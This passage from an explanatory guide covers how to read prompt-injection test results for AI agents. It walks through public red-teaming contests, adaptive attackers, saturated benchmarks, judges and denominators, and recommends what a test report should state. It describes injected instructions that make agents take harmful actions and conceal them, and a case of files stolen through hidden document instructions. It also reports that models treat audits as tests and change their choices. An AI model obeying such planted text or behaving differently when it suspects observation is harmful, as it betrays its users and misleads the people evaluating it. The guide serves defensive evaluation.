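| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates every time. For Opus 4.6, 78.6% matches 11 broken scenarios out of 14, so three probably remained unbroken after 200 attempts each. If each attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, no scenario would have had a realistic chance of remaining unbroken after that many.

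An attacker who learns between attempts could push the observed rate back up, so a company can't correct the formula with a standard reduction. It has to measure how often attacks succeed at the number of attempts it cares about. Few developers published such figures in early 2026. VentureBeat found that Anthropic had broken down its results for Opus 4.6 by attempt count and by type of task, while OpenAI had not done so for GPT-5.2 or Google for Gemini 3. Google has since reported a test with 150 attempts per scenario.

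The type of task mattered as much as the number of attempts. Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in coding tasks, even with 200 attempts. A company that relied on that result alone when letting the model operate a computer would have badly underestimated the risk.

By July, the computer-use results were much better. Shade's attacks succeeded in 7 of the 14 scenarios against Opus 4.8 and in 1 against Opus 5. This is strong evidence of progress against that kind of attacker, although Anthropic may have updated Shade between the two reports.

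### Attacks from a public contest

Opus 5's rates in the table came from a fixed set of attacks that people had written in a public contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier contest, which Gray Swan used as the model for this one. In the earlier contest, 464 people competed over three weeks for $40,000 in prizes by planting text in emails, code, web pages and other material that an agent would read. Gray Swan hid the names of the 13 models from them. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

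To succeed in most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a specified harmful action, such as marking an urgent email as read, and keep any sign of this out of the agent's final reply. A program checked the action and an LLM scored the reply.

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). But with about 12,000 attempts, participants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

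Dziemian and colleagues turned the contest into a benchmark by taking up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679. Most had worked on models that were easy to break, and only 44 had worked on Opus 4.5. When they replayed the full set, 2.5% of the attacks worked on Opus 4.5 and 53% on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL 235B.

How well an attack worked on other models depended heavily on which model it had first beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, whereas none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen worked on Opus 4.5. A strong model can therefore show a low attack success rate on such a benchmark partly because most of the attacks worked only on weaker models. Many of the attacks also failed when the researchers retried them on the model they had originally beaten.

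For the benchmark used on Opus 5, contest participants attacked 28 new scenarios. Gray Swan and its partners then selected 1,130 attacks that worked on many models, which makes the set harder than a random sample but leaves out attacks that exploit a weakness found in only one model. Opus 5 didn't exist during the contest, so nobody could look for weaknesses specific to it. Anthropic acknowledges a related problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose score isn't directly comparable with the others because it took part in the contest.

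The 2.0% is good evidence that Opus 5 resists attacks that people had developed against earlier models. It isn't an estimate of what the same people could do if they spent three weeks attacking Opus 5.

### How fixed tests age

A fixed test becomes less informative as models improve. In 2026, Anthropic stopped reporting results on another Gray Swan benchmark, Agent Red Teaming (ART), because its models had scored at or near perfect for several releases. In July 2026, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI said that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used tests of robustness. A perfect score on a saturated test shows that a model hasn't become worse at resisting old attacks, but it can't show which of two good models is safer.

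Anthropic warns in the system cards for Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 that fixed datasets of known attacks can create a false sense of security. A model that passes one benchmark may still fail another that contains different attacks. The security company PromptArmor reports in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks succeed on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known benchmark has broken.

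Dziemian and colleagues plan to replace their attacks and scenarios regularly through new contests. This keeps the test difficult but makes results from different dates hard to compare, as the rise in Opus 5's rates between July and September showed.

Even a test that uses new attacks can miss a weakness if it leaves out the route an attacker would use. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) described that model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test included, but was also more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the model had become weaker against instructions in text that users paste in themselves.

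An employee might easily copy a customer's email into the chat window and ask the assistant to draft a reply. The text would then reach the model as part of the employee's message, without passing through the filter on incoming mail. A test that planted the same text only in the inbox would miss this route.

### Clean results from adaptive tests

An adaptive test can also produce false confidence, most obviously when the attacker is weak. In computer-use tests, an early version of Shade had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.5 with extended reasoning. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger version, which succeeded against the same model 28.0% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. The earlier 0% therefore reflected the attacker's limits. The early version also had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.6, so a company that kept using it would have concluded that both models were safe.

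Some clean runs contain no attack. If all 60 runs are clean but the attacking model refused to write 45 of the attacks, only 15 runs count, and the upper bound on the attack success rate is 18% rather than 5%. Runs in which the assistant never opens the email carrying the planted text don't count either. Anthropic dealt with this in its browser tests of Opus 4.6 by counting only injections that the model had viewed.

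A judge that misses successful attacks has a similar effect. If it detects only a share *t* of them, the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean runs rises from 3/*n* to about 3/(*tn*). If the judge detects half, 60 clean runs can rule out only failure rates above 10%.

Even an accurate judge can apply a definition of success that is too narrow for the company. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, when Opus 4.5 carried out the attacker's action, its reply met the remaining criteria, such as hiding the attack, only 23.7% of the time. Since 0.5% of attempts counted as successes, the model must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. If the office assistant emailed a file to a stranger and then told the employee so, the contest's rules would count the attack as failed, even though the stranger would have the file.

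The model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a LessWrong post by cheema, discusses Anthropic's general audits of how Claude Mythos 5.2 behaves. In 43% of the transcripts, signals inside the model suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected a choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. These weren't prompt injection tests, and cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed. Still, the company running the guardrail test would be wise to fill its test mailbox with believable customers rather than placeholders such as "Test User 1".

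People can also overstate the result of a good test when they repeat it. For Opus 5 in a web browser, Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, claims more than that, although the article explains that the result depended on auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios.

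Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of browser tasks, attackers could still break up to 2.3% of such tasks within ten attempts, by the 3/*n* rule. The scenarios also covered only attacks through the browser. Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the test, can also read files on the user's computer. VentureBeat reported that days after Cowork's launch in early 2026, when it ran on older models, PromptArmor stole confidential files from it using instructions hidden in a document in the user's folder.

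### When a test overstates the danger

Other tests make an agent look more vulnerable than it would be in use. Participants in the public contest could read the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew which tool call they had to cause. An outsider who emails the office assistant would have to guess most of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks in which the attacker plants one text and can't respond to what the agent does next.

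Shade had similar advantages. In the tests of Opus 4.6, for example, the model was certain to encounter the planted text, and Anthropic expects attacks to succeed less often in real use.

A test without safeguards can exaggerate the risk of a product that always has them. When Anthropic removed every safeguard, attackers succeeded in 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 in the browser. That figure is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure the risk to Claude Cowork users, because Cowork always runs with safeguards. A company still can't assume that safeguards will solve the problem. For Opus 4.6 on computer-use tasks, the safeguards of the time lowered attackers' success rate within 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%.

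The choice of denominator can change the result as much as any of these assumptions. Contest participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted about 68,000 of their 272,000 attempts. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. A reader who sees only one of these rates could easily compare it with a rate from another test that uses a different denominator.

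A low success rate can still matter if the attack is easy to repeat. If someone sent the same email to 5,000 companies whose assistants each had a 0.2% chance of following its instructions, about ten assistants would follow them.

### What a test report should state

A reader can judge how far a result extends only if the report describes the system, the attacker and how the testers counted. The table lists the main facts to report, with invented entries for the office assistant.

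| What to state | Entry for the office assistant |
|---|---|
| System and date | Version 3.2, with its model, system prompt and tools unchanged throughout; November 2026 |
| Guardrails in place | Tool-permission rules on; every approval request granted automatically |
| Attackers and their knowledge | 12 scripted personas with fixed lines, ordinary logins and no access to the system prompt |
| Age of the attacks | Written in October 2026 and not used to improve the assistant |
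| Entry points and goals | Chat window only; obtain a customer record that the persona has no right to see |
| Scenarios and attempts | 12 scripts, five new conversations each |
| Failures | 0 of 60 conversations; 0 of 12 scripts |
| Runs left out | None |
| Judge | A program that checks replies, tool calls and outgoing mail; it caught all 20 leaks planted to test it |
| Ordinary work | 94 of 100 honest tasks completed |

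The same caution applies to the row about the judge. The judge caught all 20 leaks, but it could still miss up to about 14% of similar leaks (the 3/*n* rule gives an approximate limit of 15%).

With these facts, the company can replace its claim that the assistant is "secure against prompt injection and social engineering" with one that the test supports:

> In November 2026, we tested version 3.2 of our assistant with 12 scripted attackers who typed into the chat window. None of them obtained a customer record in 60 conversations. We are 95% confident that these scripts succeed less than 5% of the time on average, although a single script could succeed much more often. We did not test instructions hidden in emails, notes or documents, attackers who change their approach after a refusal, or the employees who approve the assistant's actions.
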